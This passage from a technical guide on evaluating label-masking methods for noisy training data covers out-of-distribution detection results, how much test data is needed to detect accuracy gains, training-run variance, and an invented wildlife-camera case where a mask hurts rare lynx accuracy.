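In May 2026, Mao, Zhou and colleagues, in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested seven such methods, most of which combine selection with relabelling or other techniques. They froze each trained network and computed an energy score from its class scores z_k:

E = −log Σ exp(z_k)

A high energy means no class has a high score, so the input is probably unfamiliar. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise. The similar images come from CIFAR-100, and the very different ones come from five collections, including house numbers and textures.

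| Method | Accuracy | AUC, similar images | AUC, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.3% | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| PSSCL | 95.6% | 0.907 | 0.923 |
| LongReMix | 95.1% | 0.802 | 0.676 |
| DivideMix | 94.6% | 0.824 | 0.772 |
| RRL | 93.9% | 0.483 | 0.511 |
| UNICON | 93.7% | 0.816 | 0.929 |
| L2B | 88.4% | 0.723 | 0.755 |

RRL and UNICON are almost equally accurate, but RRL is no better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images. Mao and colleagues attribute such failures to familiar images that a network misclassifies with low confidence, because their scores overlap with those of unfamiliar images. But on Food-101N, a set of food photographs with real label errors, RRL had both the highest accuracy and the best detection.

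Most of the results are single runs, and some look doubtful. On two different sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, five of the six methods have the same AUC to the last digit, although their accuracies differ. *HamBR* (2026) is probably not an independent replication, because it lists identical figures for DivideMix and RRL. The detection results also include no ordinarily trained network, so they do not show whether these methods made detection worse or only failed to repair the damage from the noise. Anyone testing a mask should therefore also run the detector on the unmasked network.

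### How large a gain the test can detect

For a network with accuracy p on n independent test cases, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an 80% accuracy is 0.4 points on 10,000 test cases and 2.8 points on a group of 200. The difference between two networks' accuracies includes the uncertainty of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large if they were tested on different cases. The true gain must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

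A paired comparison is more sensitive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting the two networks' scores on each case and computing the standard error of the mean difference. For right-or-wrong answers and a small gain, this standard error is roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of cases and d is the share that exactly one of the networks gets right. The last column assumes that d is 10%.

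| Test cases | Standard error of one score | Detectable gain, unpaired | Detectable gain, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 5.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 11.2 points | 6.3 points |

Many of the gains from masking are between one and three points, too small to confirm or rule out with a group of 200 cases. Detecting a two-point change in a rare group takes about 2,000 cases, even with pairing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates the required number of cases before a test. Its documentation cites evidence that standard language test sets are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

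The cases also have to be independent. Miller found that the correct standard error for a reading test with several questions per passage was about three times the naive one. Similarly, two hundred flood readings from five storms may provide little more information than five independent cases.

Results also vary between training runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Nearly all of this was luck with the particular test images, since Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied by only 0.03 points. The runs differed much more on data unlike the training set. For ImageNet networks, true accuracy varied by 0.03 points on familiar images and 0.26 points on sketches.

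Some training is far less stable. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, a language model, the standard deviation between runs was 2.24 points. With five runs per method, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of 2.24 × √(2/5), or 1.4 points. Giving both methods the same seed helps little, because a tiny change at the start can produce the full variation between runs.

Five runs each with and without the mask is a sensible minimum, with more for shifted data or unstable training. More runs do not make up for a small test group, because every run is tested on the same few cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also compares a model with itself, which is a useful check. For a mask, this means training a second batch of unmasked networks and comparing it with the first. If the second batch shows a "gain" as large as the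 mask's, the results are no evidence that the mask helped.

### Signs of trouble

Some problems are visible in the mask itself. If it drops 10% of all targets but 60% of one class, either the annotators labeled that class very badly or the network has not learned it. Inspecting a few dozen of the dropped targets will usually show which.

Some masked targets may also turn out to be correct, which is normal, especially on fairly clean data. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, an average of 51% of flagged labels were actually wrong, but only 20% were on CIFAR-10. If masked targets are wrong no more often than targets in the data as a whole, the mask is not finding errors, and any gain must have another cause.

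Masking slightly more targets than the noise rate can help, as it did for Co-teaching. But if the best masking rate is far above the noise rate, such as 50% when a hand check finds 5% errors, the mask probably works by limiting overfitting. Weight decay or a smaller network might do the same without discarding any targets.

The most serious warning sign is that average error falls while error on extremes or rare groups rises. Tuning the mask further to reduce average error makes this worse, because it favors masks that drop whatever is hard to predict.

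### An invented case

In this invented example, a team classifies photographs from wildlife cameras into ten species. Volunteers labelled 60,000 training photographs, including 600 of lynx, and a check of 400 labels found 8% wrong. The team's mask drops the 15% of targets with the highest losses, choosing them again every epoch. Each score below is an average over five runs, after equal tuning. The team has checked all the test labels, and uses photographs of farm animals as the unfamiliar inputs.

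| Training | Familiar forests (10,000) | New forest (2,000) | Lynx (200) | AUC, farm animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All targets, early stopping | 80.0% | 68.0% | 71.0% | 0.84 |
| Random mask, 15% | 79.8% | 67.9% | 70.0% | 0.84 |
| Fixed mask, 15% | 81.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% | 0.83 |
| Recomputed mask, 15% | 81.5% | 69.2% | 55.0% | 0.83 |

In familiar forests, the recomputed mask gains 1.5 points over early stopping, with a paired standard error of 0.3 and a 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.1. The random mask gains nothing, so the improvement depends on which targets are masked. The fixed mask is nearly as good, so recomputing is not worth the extra work. In the new forest, the gain is 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.7, which is encouraging but could be chance.

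For the other two comparisons, the team takes 12,000 training photographs with expert labels and changes 8% of the labels to mimic the volunteers' confusions. Accuracy is 74.0% without a mask, 75.0% with the team's mask and 76.0% with an oracle mask, so the team's mask captures about half of the possible gain. On the clean labels, the mask lowers accuracy from 76.6% to 76.0%, so its benefit on the noisy labels comes from removing errors.

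The recomputed mask loses 16 points on lynx, averaged over runs, with an interval of roughly 10 to 22. It drops 62% of the lynx labels, and of the 100 dropped labels the team inspects, 93 are correct. The verdict is to reject this mask despite its better average, because the cameras are there partly to find lynx.

The team then tries a fixed mask that may drop at most 8% of the examples of any species, and tests it on new photographs. Compared with early stopping, accuracy is 1.2 points higher in familiar forests and 1 point lower on 200 new lynx photographs. The lynx difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3. The capped mask is good enough for counting common species, but for lynx the team should keep using the unmasked network until it has about 2,000 test photographs of them.
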